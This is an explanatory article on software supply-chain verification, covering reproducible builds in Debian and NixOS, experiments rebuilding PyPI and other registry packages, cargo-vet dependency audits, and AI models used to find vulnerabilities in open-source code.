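A more immediate problem is that most users never benefit from the rebuilds. Debian's package manager, APT, normally checks that a package comes from Debian, but not whether anyone has reproduced it. If an attacker compromised one of Debian's build machines, rebuilders might notice the mismatch within days while users went on installing the package. Malka and colleagues wrote in 2025 that few package managers could compare a download with independent builds.

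Debian users can now try a tool called repro-threshold, which the June report presents as a demonstration. It intercepts each download and requests a signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders. It installs a package only if it can also confirm all of that package's dependencies. If each package had a 97.2% chance of being reproducible, independently of the others, a program with 19 dependencies would pass only 57% of the time.

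In practice the odds are better, because basic packages fail less often than others. According to the same report, every package in Debian's basic container image for unstable was reproducible. But on Levsen's figures, a strict installer would have refused about one in six packages among trixie's security updates for amd64. Users would then have had to either install an unconfirmed file or keep software with a known flaw.

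### PyTorch from source and from PyPI

Most AI software in Python depends on PyTorch, which is a difficult case for these methods. The project's own automated workflow builds the large compiled libraries in the official Linux wheel. On Intel and AMD machines, the wheel also includes Intel's closed-source Math Kernel Library, so even the version without NVIDIA's libraries contains machine code that outsiders cannot rebuild from source.

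Debian compiles PyTorch from source on its own machines. Its packagers remove files that do not meet Debian's rules for free software. They also use Debian's own packages in place of many of the libraries bundled with PyTorch, and replace Intel's library with an open-source one. A fix to a shared library can then reach PyTorch without a new PyTorch release, and rebuilders can test each part separately.

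This version runs only on the CPU. Debian has a second PyTorch package for NVIDIA GPUs, but keeps it in its contrib section because it needs NVIDIA's closed software. Levsen's list of what reproduce.debian.net covers includes Debian's main section and its firmware, but not contrib. The high rates therefore do not include the NVIDIA package.

NixOS users can choose between `torch`, which Nix compiles from source, and `torch-bin`, which unpacks the official wheel and adjusts it to fit the system. Unpacking a wheel gives the same result every time, so a package like `torch-bin` can pass a reproducibility test even though nobody has rebuilt the machine code inside it. Users can also compile `torch` with GPU support, but NixOS's build service generally does not build packages that depend on closed software. Malka and colleagues tested only packages that this service had built, so their results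 exclude the GPU version. Guix's main collection excludes closed software and offers only a CPU version of PyTorch.

Distribution packages also lag behind upstream releases. Debian 13, released in August 2025, included PyTorch 2.6, which dated from January of that year. The inference server vLLM usually requires one exact, recent version of PyTorch, so people who run such servers mostly install the official wheel.

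## Rebuilding packages from public registries: two experiments of 2026

Most people who run inference servers install wheels from PyPI, so the rebuilds in Debian and NixOS do not protect them. In July and August 2026, two research teams published large experiments on whether outsiders can rebuild the files on PyPI and similar registries. Both teams failed to rebuild or match a large share of the packages, and the causes they traced were mostly harmless. That makes it hard to tell when a mismatch indicates an attack.

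### Why registries are harder than distributions

Debian and NixOS keep records of their builds, but PyPI and npm receive only the finished file from the maintainer. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), npm accepts any archive, even one with no connection to public source code. Anyone who wants to rebuild a package must first find the right repository and commit, then work out which build tools, versions and commands the maintainer used.

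A package can pass a reproducibility test and still be hard for an outsider to rebuild. In an experiment that Pohl and colleagues describe, all the npm packages built reproducibly, but the researchers ran only npm's standard packing command. They skipped the separate steps that many JavaScript projects use to translate and compress their code before packing.

### LastPyMile and phantom files

It is also possible to compare a published file with its repository without rebuilding anything. Vu, Massacci and colleagues (2021), in *LastPyMile*, presented a tool that works in three steps:

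1. It goes through every commit on every branch of the repository, computes the hash of each file and collects the lines of code.
2. It unpacks the published artifact and does the same for the files inside.
3. It reports phantom files, whose hashes appear nowhere in the repository's history, and the lines in them that are new.

Searching the whole history avoids having to guess which commit a release came from. But an attacker could put an old, vulnerable version of a file into a release, and the tool would accept it.

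Vu and colleagues found that 65% of artifacts from popular Python packages differed from their repositories, but only 5.8% of the artifacts differed in a Python file. The rest of the mismatched artifacts differed only in other files, such as the metadata that packaging tools write.

This suggested a way to make malware scanners more useful. The scanner Bandit, with extra rules for suspicious code, raised 1,398 alerts on the genuine package urllib3 and 1,044 on urlib3, a malicious imitation, so the total number of alerts didn't help tell them apart. When Vu and colleagues counted only alerts on phantom lines, the genuine package had none and the imitation had 12. They published such figures for only three genuine and three malicious packages, so the separation may not hold across PyPI.

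The method also depends on having the right repository. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *PYRADAR*, found that about 30% of PyPI releases did not name a repository. Another 3,212 packages named the sample project from Python's packaging tutorial, presumably because their maintainers had never replaced the placeholder. Gao and colleagues also found that LastPyMile reported 15,581 phantom files in a release of the scientific library SciPy because it ignored submodules, which are repositories nested inside other repositories. A count that included the submodules found no phantom files.

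### Following 12,180 releases from PyPI

Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, tested two tools that try to infer how a maintainer built a package. Macaron is from Oracle, where White works, and OSS Rebuild is from Google. As Suozzo (2025) explained in *Introducing OSS Rebuild*, Google's tool guesses the build instructions from the package's published metadata, rebuilds the package, and compares the result with the published file after removing differences such as compression. If they match, Google publishes a signed attestation that includes the instructions, so that others can repeat the build. Maintainers do not have to do anything. According to the project's public page, *OSS Rebuild*, the service covers only the most popular packages in each registry, but anyone can run the software on other packages, as Dietrich and White did.

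Their sample contained up to five recent releases of each of 2,447 highly ranked packages. The percentages below are shares of the whole sample.

| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases in the sample | 12,180 (100%) | 12,180 (100%) |
| Pure Python, with no compiled parts | 10,449 (85.8%) | 10,449 (85.8%) |
| The tool produced a wheel | 7,106 (58.3%) | 5,908 (48.5%) |
| The wheel was byte-identical to PyPI's | 1,092 (9.0%) | 1,131 (9.3%) |
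| The Python code in PyPI's wheel matched the repository | 5,960 (48.9%) | 5,541 (45.5%) |
| The code matched and the wheels were equivalent after normalisation | 3,588 (29.5%) | 4,374 (35.9%) |

Dietrich and White report higher rates because they divide by the number of releases that reached each stage. Macaron rebuilt 68.0% of the pure Python releases, and 15.4% of those rebuilds were byte-identical. OSS Rebuild rebuilt 56.5%, of which 19.1% were byte-identical. Each tool exactly reproduced only about one in eleven of all the releases in the sample.

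Neither tool can build packages with compiled parts, so Dietrich and White removed 1,731 releases at the start. This is a serious gap for AI software, since PyTorch and many of the packages around it contain compiled code.

Macaron failed most often because it could not find a repository (1,400 of 3,343 failures). OSS Rebuild often found no suitable wheel on PyPI to compare with, could not identify the commit, or finished a build without producing the expected file. In 295 cases, OSS Rebuild failed because it looked for a folder whose name differed from the real one only in capital letters or dashes. Better tools could therefore raise the rates without maintainers changing anything.

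LiteLLM was among the failures. OSS Rebuild did not support the program that builds LiteLLM 1.83.13, and Macaron could not obtain the exact version of a build tool required by a test release of 1.84.0. Both releases came after the first attack on LiteLLM, in March, so users had good reason to want an independent check. By October LiteLLM was partly written in Rust, so the experiment would have excluded it.

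### Ignoring harmless differences

Two wheels can contain the same program and still have different hashes. Every wheel has a file called WHEEL, which names the build tool and its version. Another file, RECORD, lists the hashes of the other files, so a change to any of them also changes RECORD.

Dietrich and White's own program, daleq4py, converts each wheel into a list of facts about its contents and applies a set of rules to the list. Two wheels A and B count as equivalent if norm(A) = norm(B), where norm stands for the result of applying the rules. Among other things, the rules:

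- ignore the name and version of the build tool if it is on a list of trusted tools;
- ignore RECORD, because daleq4py computes the hashes itself;
- remove comments and layout from Python files before hashing them;
- treat a licence file as unchanged if it has only moved from one standard folder to another.

With these rules, 60.2% of Macaron's rebuilds and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's were equivalent to the wheel on PyPI. These figures cover only releases whose Python code had already matched the repository. That earlier check excluded 1,146 Macaron rebuilds and 367 from OSS Rebuild, some only because a file was missing. A wheel with added malicious Python code would normally have failed it too. As a share of all the wheels each tool produced, the rates are 50.5% for Macaron and 74.0% for OSS Rebuild.

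Every rule could also help an attacker hide malicious code. Dietrich and White argue that their rules discard only information that cannot affect what a package does, but they base this on a careful reading of the rules, not a machine-checked proof. Comments may be an exception, because Python does not run them but a program can open its own source file and read them as data. An attacker who had already placed an innocent-looking file reader in the repository could add the harmful part to the wheel as a comment, and daleq4py would ignore it. This attack would be elaborate, but the XZ backdoor was also split between the repository and the release.

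Some developers object in principle to looser comparisons. In a mailing-list discussion, Ed Warnicke asked for a definition of equivalence under which two independent people would always reach the same verdict. David Wheeler replied that different parties can disagree (Wheeler 2023, *Introducing: Semantically reproducible builds*). Checking whether two hashes are the same leaves no room for such disagreement. Published rules like daleq4py's partly answer the objection, because everyone who runs them on the same two wheels should get the same answer, even if some people think a particular rule is too generous.

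### Four registries compared

Solarin and colleagues studied the newest releases, as of May 2026, of 34,005 packages from PyPI, npm, crates.io (for the language Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby). They left out packages without a link to a public repository. Their tool, AVP, uses only the published file, the linked repository and any attestation.

If there is no attestation and the file records no commit, AVP looks for a version label that matches the release. If it finds none, it searches for a commit that mentions the version number, from seven days before the upload to two days after. As a last resort, it takes the latest commit before the upload. It then builds the package with the registry's standard commands rather than the maintainer's own workflow, which an attacker might have altered.

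AVP reports the strictest of three levels that the result satisfies:

- **L1:** The two artifacts are identical byte for byte.
- **L2:** They contain the same files with the same contents, but the archives may differ in timestamps, file order, compression or permissions.
- **L3:** The remaining differences are all on a fixed list of files and fields that should not affect how the program runs, such as package metadata.

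A fourth level would accept different code that behaves the same way. Solarin and colleagues did not test this level, because the analysis it needs can be incomplete or wrong.

L3 may already allow too much. Its list includes `_version.py`, a file that build tools often generate to store the version number. The file is ordinary Python code that many packages run as they start, so an attacker could put malicious code there if AVP ignores everything in the file and not just the version number. Solarin and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be too permissive and say that an L3 match does not prove the differences harmless.

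For packages without attestations, the results were:

| Registry | AVP completed a comparison | Of these, verified at L1, L2 or L3 | Verified overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65.3% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56.3% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 31.7% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 26.9% |

The last column is the product of the other two. For PyPI, 0.491 × 0.646 = 0.317, so AVP could verify slightly less than a third of the packages it tried. The share for the whole registry is lower, because 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry, had no valid repository link. If those packages count as unverified, PyPI's rate falls to between 18% and 27%.

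Crates.io did better than npm and the other registries, partly because Rust's packaging tool writes the commit into the published file.

### Why attestations helped so little

Packages with attestations did much better. On npm, AVP completed a comparison for 72.4% of them and verified 73.2% of those. The figures for packages without attestations were 50.9% and 52.9%. Projects that publish attestations may also be better organised in other ways, so the difference doesn't show that attestations make packages verifiable.

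To separate the two explanations, Solarin and colleagues ran AVP twice on the same attested packages, once with the attestations and once without. The attestations raised the share of verified packages by 3.6 percentage points on PyPI, 1.5 on npm and 0.8 on crates.io, while on RubyGems the share fell by 0.9. Even when AVP ignored the attestations, the share it verified on PyPI was 39.9 points higher for attested packages than for unattested ones. AVP verified about 32% of unattested PyPI packages, about 72% of attested packages when it ignored the attestations, and about 75% when it used them.

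A likely reason is that careful projects label their releases consistently, so AVP could usually find the right commit anyway. An attestation also does not list the build tool versions, which a rebuilder often lacks.

Sometimes an attestation leads to the wrong commit. Dietrich and White found this with version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python testing package. Its attestation named the commit that had started the release workflow, but the version number changed only in a later commit, so Macaron followed the attestation and built version 1.5.1 instead. OSS Rebuild used the version label and chose the right commit. Macaron's developers have since fixed the problem.

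Attestations are still useful despite the small gain, because they provide signed evidence of which workflow produced the file, whereas a correct guess about the commit provides no such evidence.

### What caused the mismatches

Solarin and colleagues first examined 48 mismatched artifacts by hand, which took 30 to 60 minutes each. They then had an AI coding agent investigate 134 more. For every suspected cause, the agent had to correct it in the build and show that the result came closer to the published file. It identified 185 causes, and three kinds accounted for 61% of them:

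- In 47 cases the build tools or dependencies had different versions. The maintainer of tidesurf 0.2.1, for example, had used version 3.2.3 of the translator Cython, but AVP installed 3.2.6, which generated different C code.
- In 38 cases the release workflow had changed the source code before building, often to insert a version number.
- In 28 cases the workflow had generated extra files that the standard build commands do not produce.

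Solarin and colleagues tried to remedy the last two by repeating the maintainers' own workflows on 210 packages from crates.io and npm, but this improved the result for only five. Even packages that AVP could easily reproduce failed about nine times out of ten, because the workflows did not run properly outside GitHub. The researchers recommend that build services record the tool versions and build steps during each build and store them with the artifact, much as Debian does with its `.buildinfo` files.

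A package's popularity, size and age had little effect on whether AVP could verify it. The build tool mattered far more. On PyPI, packages built with the modern tool hatchling often matched at L1 or L2, while those built with old-style `setup.py` commands rarely matched at all, so changing the build tool may make a package easier to verify. Packages with compiled parts also did badly.

Solarin and colleagues also compared AVP with OSS Rebuild on 600 popular packages from PyPI, npm and crates.io. AVP verified 331 (55%) and OSS Rebuild 158 (26%). Much of the difference came from crates.io packages outside OSS Rebuild's usual coverage, where AVP verified 74 of 100 and OSS Rebuild none. OSS Rebuild did better on the npm packages it covers, verifying 46 to AVP's 39, because people have written build instructions for some of them. The researchers were comparing their own tool with a single version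 of OSS Rebuild, and they say they may have missed features that need more configuration. Neither tool could verify 71 of the 100 popular PyPI packages that OSS Rebuild does not cover, which matters more to PyPI users than the difference between the tools.

### What a mismatch means

If most mismatches are harmless, a single mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. A made-up example shows how weak. Suppose a registry rebuilds 100,000 new releases, and assume that:

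- attackers have tampered with 10 of them during the build or upload;
- the tool rebuilds every release from the right source;
- all 10 tampered releases fail to match.

The first number is invented, and the other two assumptions are generous. If *t* is the share of releases with tampering, here 0.0001, and *f* is the share of clean releases that fail to match, the share of alarms that are real is *t* / (*t* + *f*(1 − *t*)).

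| Check | Clean releases that fail (*f*) | False alarms | Real attacks among the alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-for-byte comparison, close to OSS Rebuild's result on PyPI | 80% | 79,992 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Comparison after normalisation, close to OSS Rebuild's result with daleq4py | 20% | 19,998 | 1 in 2,001 |
| Byte-for-byte comparison at the failure rate of Debian's forky on amd64 | 2.8% | 2,800 | 1 in 281 |
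| Alarm only if a package's earlier releases all matched (invented rate) | 0.5% | 500 | 1 in 51 |

Under these assumptions, 1 release in 10,000 is malicious before any check, and a byte-for-byte mismatch raises the chance only to 1 in 8,000. A match is far more informative because, under the same assumptions, it rules out tampering after the source stage. For now, rebuilding is therefore better at clearing packages than at catching attackers. OSS Rebuild fits this pattern, since it publishes an attestation when a package matches.

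People also have to investigate the alarms. Vu and colleagues reported that in 2020 PyPI received 1,874 updates a day and had fewer than ten administrators. A byte-for-byte check with an 80% failure rate would have given them about 1,500 alarms a day. Dietrich and White warn of alert fatigue, in which engineers who see too many false alarms begin to ignore the real ones too.

Normalisation cuts the false alarms in the example by three quarters, and checking packages sooner could also reduce them. Solarin and colleagues suggest that registries check packages at publication, at first only publishing the results and warnings, and later setting stricter requirements for popular or critical packages. A rebuild within minutes of the upload would often install the same tool versions that the maintainer used, and so avoid the most common cause of mismatches. These checks need not take prohibitively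 long. Dietrich and White made roughly 20,900 rebuild attempts in 24 days on one Apple computer, or about 1.7 minutes each. By comparison, the malicious release in the second attack on LiteLLM, in October, was available for an hour and 44 minutes before PyPI quarantined it.

A registry could also consider a package's history, as in the last row of the table. LiteLLM's 20 releases before the March attack all matched their commits, so a mismatch in the next one would have deserved immediate attention. Most alarms would probably be false, because projects sometimes change their build tools. But 0.5% of 1,874 daily updates is about nine alarms, which a small team could investigate.

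In a 2026 talk at the FOSDEM conference, Suozzo pointed out that a rebuild of the compromised XZ package would have matched the published version. Google's OSS Rebuild therefore now also records which files a build opens, which programs it runs and what it downloads, so that analysts can compare one version's build with the next. In the XZ build, a program read test files although the tests were switched off, and a simple text tool wrote a file of machine code, which normally only compilers do. Suozzo admitted that these signs are obvious "with the benefit of hindsight".

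None of these measures covers releases that a tool cannot rebuild at all, and PyPI has many of them. If a registry lets these releases through without a warning, attackers have a reason to choose packages with compiled parts or unusual build tools. But flagging every such release would bring back most of the false alarms.

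## Shared review of dependencies with cargo-vet

A successful rebuild links a file to its source code but does not show whether anybody has read that source. Some users of Rust, the language whose packages crates.io distributes, track this with cargo-vet, a free tool from Mozilla. It records who has reviewed which version of a package (called a crate in Rust) and raises an error when a project adds a version that no trusted person has reviewed.

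According to the tool's manual, Mozilla's *Cargo Vet*, such records are rare because reviewing every line of other people's code takes so long that even large, well-resourced companies often don't do it. Cargo-vet therefore lets projects share reviews, read only what has changed since an earlier version, and postpone the remaining reviews.

### What an audit certifies

An auditor certifies a crate against a written criterion, and cargo-vet comes with two. "Safe-to-run" means that a developer can compile, run and test the crate without surprises, such as the crate reading sensitive files, contacting untrusted addresses or mining cryptocurrency. "Safe-to-deploy" includes "safe-to-run" and also means that the crate will not introduce a serious vulnerability into production software that handles untrusted input.

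Even safe-to-deploy does not require the auditor to check all the crate's logic. The auditor must read enough to understand every "unsafe" block, where the programmer has bypassed some of Rust's memory protections, and every use of powerful functions, such as those that open files or network connections. Projects can add their own criteria, such as a review by a cryptographer.

A full audit covers one whole version. A delta audit covers the changes between two versions and certifies that they preserve the criterion, so the auditor may have to read some unchanged code. A project can also import the audits of organisations it trusts. If Firefox imports Google's audits, it does not automatically get those that Google has imported from others. An exemption lets a project use a version that nobody has audited.

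Auditors read the crate as published on crates.io, because it may not match the repository. Crates are mostly source code that users compile themselves, so auditors usually read the same files that users build. In March, the published LiteLLM package contained malicious lines that were not in the repository, so an auditor working this way could have seen them.

### One update, step by step

The manual follows an invented project that depends on three crates called foo, bar and baz:

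1. A developer runs an update, which brings in a new version of each crate.
2. Cargo-vet finds no safe-to-deploy audit for any of the three versions, and the check fails. If the project runs this check automatically on every proposed change, it can refuse the update.
3. Cargo-vet works out the least that somebody has to read. For foo this is a difference of 10 lines from an audited version, and for bar 253 lines. Nobody on the project has audited any version of baz, so all 2,033 lines remain. The total is 2,296 lines.
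4. Cargo-vet searches a list of published audit sets and finds that Mozilla has audited another version of baz. Importing Mozilla's audits reduces the reading for baz to 17 lines, and the total to 280.
5. The developer reads the 280 lines and types "yes" to a statement certifying each review. Cargo-vet stores the auditor's name, the versions and the criterion in a file in the project's repository, from which other projects can import them.

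The developer could instead add all three versions to the exemptions without reading them, and the check would pass. The manual warns that doing this frequently undermines the tool's value.

### Who publishes audits, and what Firefox exempts

Google joined in 2023. According to Google's *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023), several of its projects had been auditing the same crates separately. A proposal in Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2024) noted that by December 2024 Google's combined set of audits drew on the operating systems Fuchsia and ChromiumOS, the Chromium browser and some internal projects. Smaller organisations rely on these sets. In the Tor Project's *Use cargo-vet to track our dependencies over time*, a developer wrote that the project could not audit everything itself but could use audits from Google, Mozilla and others.

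Importing audits saves work, but it also means fewer people read the code independently. If three projects import the same Google audit, one person may have read the code for all three.

In April 2026, Mozilla's configuration file for Firefox listed five imported audit sets and about 100 exemptions, all but four from the stricter criterion. The manual gives an older count of 406 crates.io dependencies for Firefox. If that number still held, roughly a quarter would have an exemption.

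Many of these exemptions are for old versions, which can serve as the starting point for delta audits, so Firefox's developers are not necessarily ignoring a quarter of the code. Somebody may have read every change since the exempted version, which protects against a new attack but would not remove a backdoor already present in that version.

### Cargo-crev and Python

An older tool, cargo-crev, collects reviews from individuals rather than organisations. Each reviewer signs and publishes their findings, and users build what Crev's developers call a web of trust. If Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, Alice can rely on Carol's reviews. Cargo-vet's designers rejected this indirect trust because Alice and Bob may be worried about different threats. However, Docs.rs' *Crate mini_vet* describes a library that can read reviews in cargo-vet's format, including some that originated in cargo-crev,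 Debian or Guix.

Python, the main language of AI software, appears to have no widely used counterpart to cargo-vet. In 2024, Crev's project page described its Python version as "still early". A team that installs an inference server from PyPI can pin the server's dependencies with hashes, but has no comparable shared list of who has reviewed their code.

### How much code has a second reader

Maintainers may already have reviewed one another's changes before a release. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) measured how often this happened in the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries, using up to ten recent updates of each package, mostly as of December 2021. The study's tool, Depdive, compared successive published versions, traced each changed line to a commit on GitHub and looked for evidence that a second person was involved.

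Depdive completed this for 24,944 of 33,895 updates. It failed on most of the others because the repository had no matching version label or because Depdive could not find or confirm the repository. The table leaves out a further 334 updates that had no changes Depdive could assess.

| Registry | Median changed lines | Median share reviewed | Updates fully reviewed | Updates with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
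| PyPI | 76.75 | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| crates.io | 75.75 | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| RubyGems | 61.25 | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| npm | 25.00 | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% |

Only 9% of the packages had full review in every update studied. Maintainers often review outsiders' contributions but not their own, which helps explain why updates tended to have either very high or very low review coverage.

The standard for counting a commit as reviewed was lenient, because the commit had to pass only one of four checks. It qualified if somebody had used GitHub's review function, if one account had proposed the change and another had merged it, if the author and the committer were different accounts, or if an external review tool had left a record. Of the commits that qualified, 60.1% had a GitHub review. Nearly all the others qualified only because a second account had merged or committed the change,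 whether or not that account's owner had read the change carefully. The commit that disabled a security feature in XZ Utils with a stray full stop would probably count as reviewed, because Jia Tan wrote it and Lasse Collin was its committer.

The study also missed some real reviews. Imtiaz and Williams emailed the maintainers of 945 packages, and 96 replied. Of these, 49% fully agreed with the analysis of their package, 34% partly agreed and 17% disagreed. Seven said that the review had taken place somewhere Depdive did not cover. Eight objected that, as the only maintainer, they had nobody else to review their changes. Only 12.5% of the respondents always required review.

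The PyPI figures leave out compiled code, which is an important part of AI packages. Depdive excluded phantom files, which appeared in 34.3% of PyPI updates and included compiled libraries. In a package such as TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, much of the Python code is an interface to a compiled core. A wheel can therefore have high review coverage even though the measure excludes the compiled code that performs most of the computation.

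### A reading budget

How much would it cost to read every update? The annual number of hours is

packages × updates per package per year × changed lines per update ÷ lines read per hour.

A project with 400 packages, close to the manual's count for Firefox, would have 2,400 updates to review each year if each package were updated six times. The median update changes about 76 lines on both crates.io and PyPI. A study of code reviews at Cisco, as summarised by Dr. Dobb's, found that engineers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less. At 300 lines an hour, the reviews would take 2,400 × 76 ÷ 300 = 608 hours a year.

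The same study found that reviewers became much less effective after about an hour. If one person can review effectively for two hours a day, 220 days a year, that gives 440 hours, so the project needs about 1.4 people. Mozilla could afford this, but a start-up running its own inference server probably could not.

The true number of hours is likely to be higher, because the total depends on the average update size, which a few very large updates can raise far above the median. If the average were five times the median, the project would need 3,040 hours. Reviewers looking for a hidden attack in a stranger's code may also read more slowly than Cisco's engineers did. Longer code is not always harder to review, either. Legoktm's *RustConf 24/Audit Rust dependencies* records a discussion in which participants said that one complicated crate had taken longer to review than crates ten times its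 size.

This budget covers only changes. *Auditing Rust Crates Effectively* (Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues, 2026) reports 160,000 lines of code in the popular web library hyper and its dependencies, 30 packages in all. At 300 lines an hour, a first reading would take 533 hours. At the same average size, 400 packages would take about 7,100 hours, nearly twelve times the annual budget. Crates vary widely in size. *RustMizan* (2026) lists 1,331 lines for once_cell, about 4 hours of reading, and 14,405 for rusqlite, about 48 hours. Firefox's file exempts an old version of each.

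Sharing reviews would reduce the number of crates that Firefox, Wasmtime (a program that runs WebAssembly code) and the Rust compiler together have to read by only about 30%, assuming they use the same versions. The manual counts 406 dependencies for Firefox, 310 for Wasmtime and 357 for the Rust compiler, or 1,073 in total. Each project shares about half of its dependencies with at least one of the others, so about 537 of the 1,073 entries are for shared crates. The 107 crates common to all three account for 321 of these entries, and the other 216 are for 108 crates that two projects use. The three projects together would therefore have to read about 751 crates instead of 1,073.

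| Change | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 packages, six updates each | 608 |
| Sharing | Three projects divide the work evenly and save 30% | 426 |
| Fewer dependencies | 300 packages instead of 400 | 456 |
| Slower updates | Three updates a year, each with 1.6 times as many changed lines | 486 |
| All three | The savings are independent | 255 |

Halving the number of updates reduces the reading by less than half, because each remaining update includes the changes from the versions the project skipped. Reviewers are spared only the lines that a later version changed again or removed. The factor of 1.6 is a guess at how many such lines there are. Removing a dependency removes the need to review its updates, but if the project still needs what the crate did, its developers have to write and review a replacement.

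Software can also reduce how much code people need to read. Zoghbi and colleagues built Cargo Scan, which marks potentially dangerous operations, such as unsafe code and access to files or networks. In their audit of hyper and its dependencies, a median of 0.2% of the lines needed inspection. Among the 10,000 most used crates, 3,434 had no such operations. This saves far more reading than sharing reviews does, but the unmarked lines can still contain ordinary errors, such as a wrong calculation.

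### Shallow audits

The fact that someone audited a crate reveals little about how carefully they read it. In a copy of cargo-vet's own audit file on Rust Digger, one auditor described checking by hand that every unsafe block in a crate stayed within the bounds of its data. Another approved a delta, the set of changes between two versions, with the comment that the only changes were to code for Miri, a testing tool. Both entries certify the code as safe-to-deploy, though the second may well have needed no further checking.

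Practice also differs between teams. At the RustConf discussion, a participant from SecureDrop, which makes software for anonymous sources, said that their small team just checked whether the comment explaining an unsafe block made sense. Fuchsia lets any trusted developer certify that code meets the two standard criteria, but it requires a specialist to assess unsafe code, which it grades separately. Projects that import audits can use detailed grades like Fuchsia's to require more than a bare approval.

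Reading each crate more carefully on its own would still miss some flaws. In Zoghbi and colleagues' audit, the safety of 30.8% of the functions depended on how other code called them. They cite a flaw in rust-embed, a tool for including files in a program. In debugging mode, it did not properly check file paths, so it could read files outside the user's chosen folder. The mistake involved three related crates, and the faulty part contained neither unsafe code nor a direct call to open a file. Cargo Scan lets an auditor mark a function as safe on the condition that its callers take certain precautions, and then shows the next auditor where to check for those precautions.

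Popular crates still need such review. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports that AI-run audits of 19 widely used crates confirmed 269 flaws, 213 of which could make a program behave unpredictably.

### Trusting the auditor

According to the cargo-vet manual, when someone submits an audit, "there is no real way to check their work". Mozilla therefore advises projects to accept audits only from people they know and would allow to approve a stranger's patch without a second reviewer. It is not always easy to judge from published records whether an auditor meets this standard. For example, one entry in Chromium's audit file names the auditor only as "Android Legacy".

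Some entries record trust in a publisher instead of a review of a particular version. An organisation can vouch in advance for every version of its own crate that a named account publishes within a set period. Mozilla's file includes such an entry from Paul Adenot, who explains that he wrote most of the crate and that Mozilla's developers reviewed the rest. A project can also trust an outside publisher in this way. Both options save a lot of work, but an attacker who takes over the account can publish a version that passes the check without review. If XZ Utils had been a crate and Jia Tan a trusted publisher, the check would have accepted the backdoored release.

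Mozilla may eventually let projects require audits from several organisations, which would make a single dishonest or careless auditor less dangerous. *Cargo Sherlock* (Hassnain, Basu and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach and treats an audit as one piece of evidence among several. It assigns penalty points to each reason for trusting a crate, with more points for weaker reasons. By default, a passed audit of the exact version gets 5 points, a passed audit of an earlier version gets 20, and the bare assumption that the crate is safe gets 100. The program then finds the set of assumptions with the lowest total penalty that implies the crate is safe.

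In one example, a crate by Alice depends on another by Bob. Relying on the first crate's many downloads adds 50 points: 30 for the claim that it has them and 20 for the rule that popular crates are safe. Relying on the developers adds 45: 20 for trusting Alice, 5 for trusting Bob, and 10 for each of two rules that link their trustworthiness to their code. The program reports the second option because its total is lower. The user can see whom they are trusting and raise the points for trusting Alice if she turns out to be careless. But the default point values came from trial and error, and a low total does not show that the code is safe.

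### Delayed patches

A project that refuses unaudited updates also refuses security fixes until someone audits them. At 300 lines an hour, reading a median update takes about 15 minutes, so most of the delay would come from waiting for a qualified person to be free. If nobody is, the project can exempt the urgent version and audit it afterwards. After the LiteLLM attack, PyPI recommended a waiting period for updates, with a similar exception for security fixes. Unlike a waiting period, which ends by itself, an exemption leaves the version unaudited until somebody reads it.

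## AI models as reviewers of open-source code

By the estimate above, just reading the updates to a project's 400 Rust dependencies would take at least 600 hours a year. AI models don't have a human reviewer's time limits, and they have become much better at this kind of work since 2025. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that scores on the academic benchmark CyberGym rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In CyberGym, the model gets a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash. This is easier than finding a flaw nobody has described, though Anthropic calls CyberGym a test of finding vulnerabilities.

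### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations early access so that they could fix their software before other companies had equally capable models. It backed the programme with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and in June it added about 150 organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

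Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. An earlier search, using a previous model, found more than 500 serious flaws. For that search, Anthropic gave Claude a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest version of each project, ordinary command-line tools and debuggers. Claude could therefore run the program to test a suspected flaw, which a person only reading the code cannot do.

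With Mythos Preview, each suspected flaw normally goes through these steps:

1. The model records the flaw as a candidate and estimates its severity.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem and decides whether it is real and how serious it is.
3. If it is real, the firm checks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainers.
4. The maintainers get time to repair the flaw before Anthropic publishes the details.
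5. Meanwhile Anthropic publishes a hash of those details. Outsiders can later use it to check that nobody has changed the account.

One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, although its auditors are among the most diligent in open source. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line that automated tests had run millions of times. The published records also include serious flaws in Linux, the web server nginx and the database PostgreSQL, and a critical one in OpenSSL, twelve years after Heartbleed. In wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, the model found a way to forge the certificates that identify websites. All this code had been public for years, so the model did some of the review that people had not done.

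### From candidates to repairs

On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Total reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
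| Patched by the project | 629 |

The firms reviewed only one candidate in six and confirmed 94.2% of those. That rate includes flaws already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. 63% of the reports that maintainers received had not gone through the outside review, so the 94.2% rate is weak evidence of how accurate those reports were.

Projects had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. In June, when the share was similarly low, Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. The hashes only partly address this objection, because they commit Anthropic to what it said about a flaw without showing that the flaw is real.

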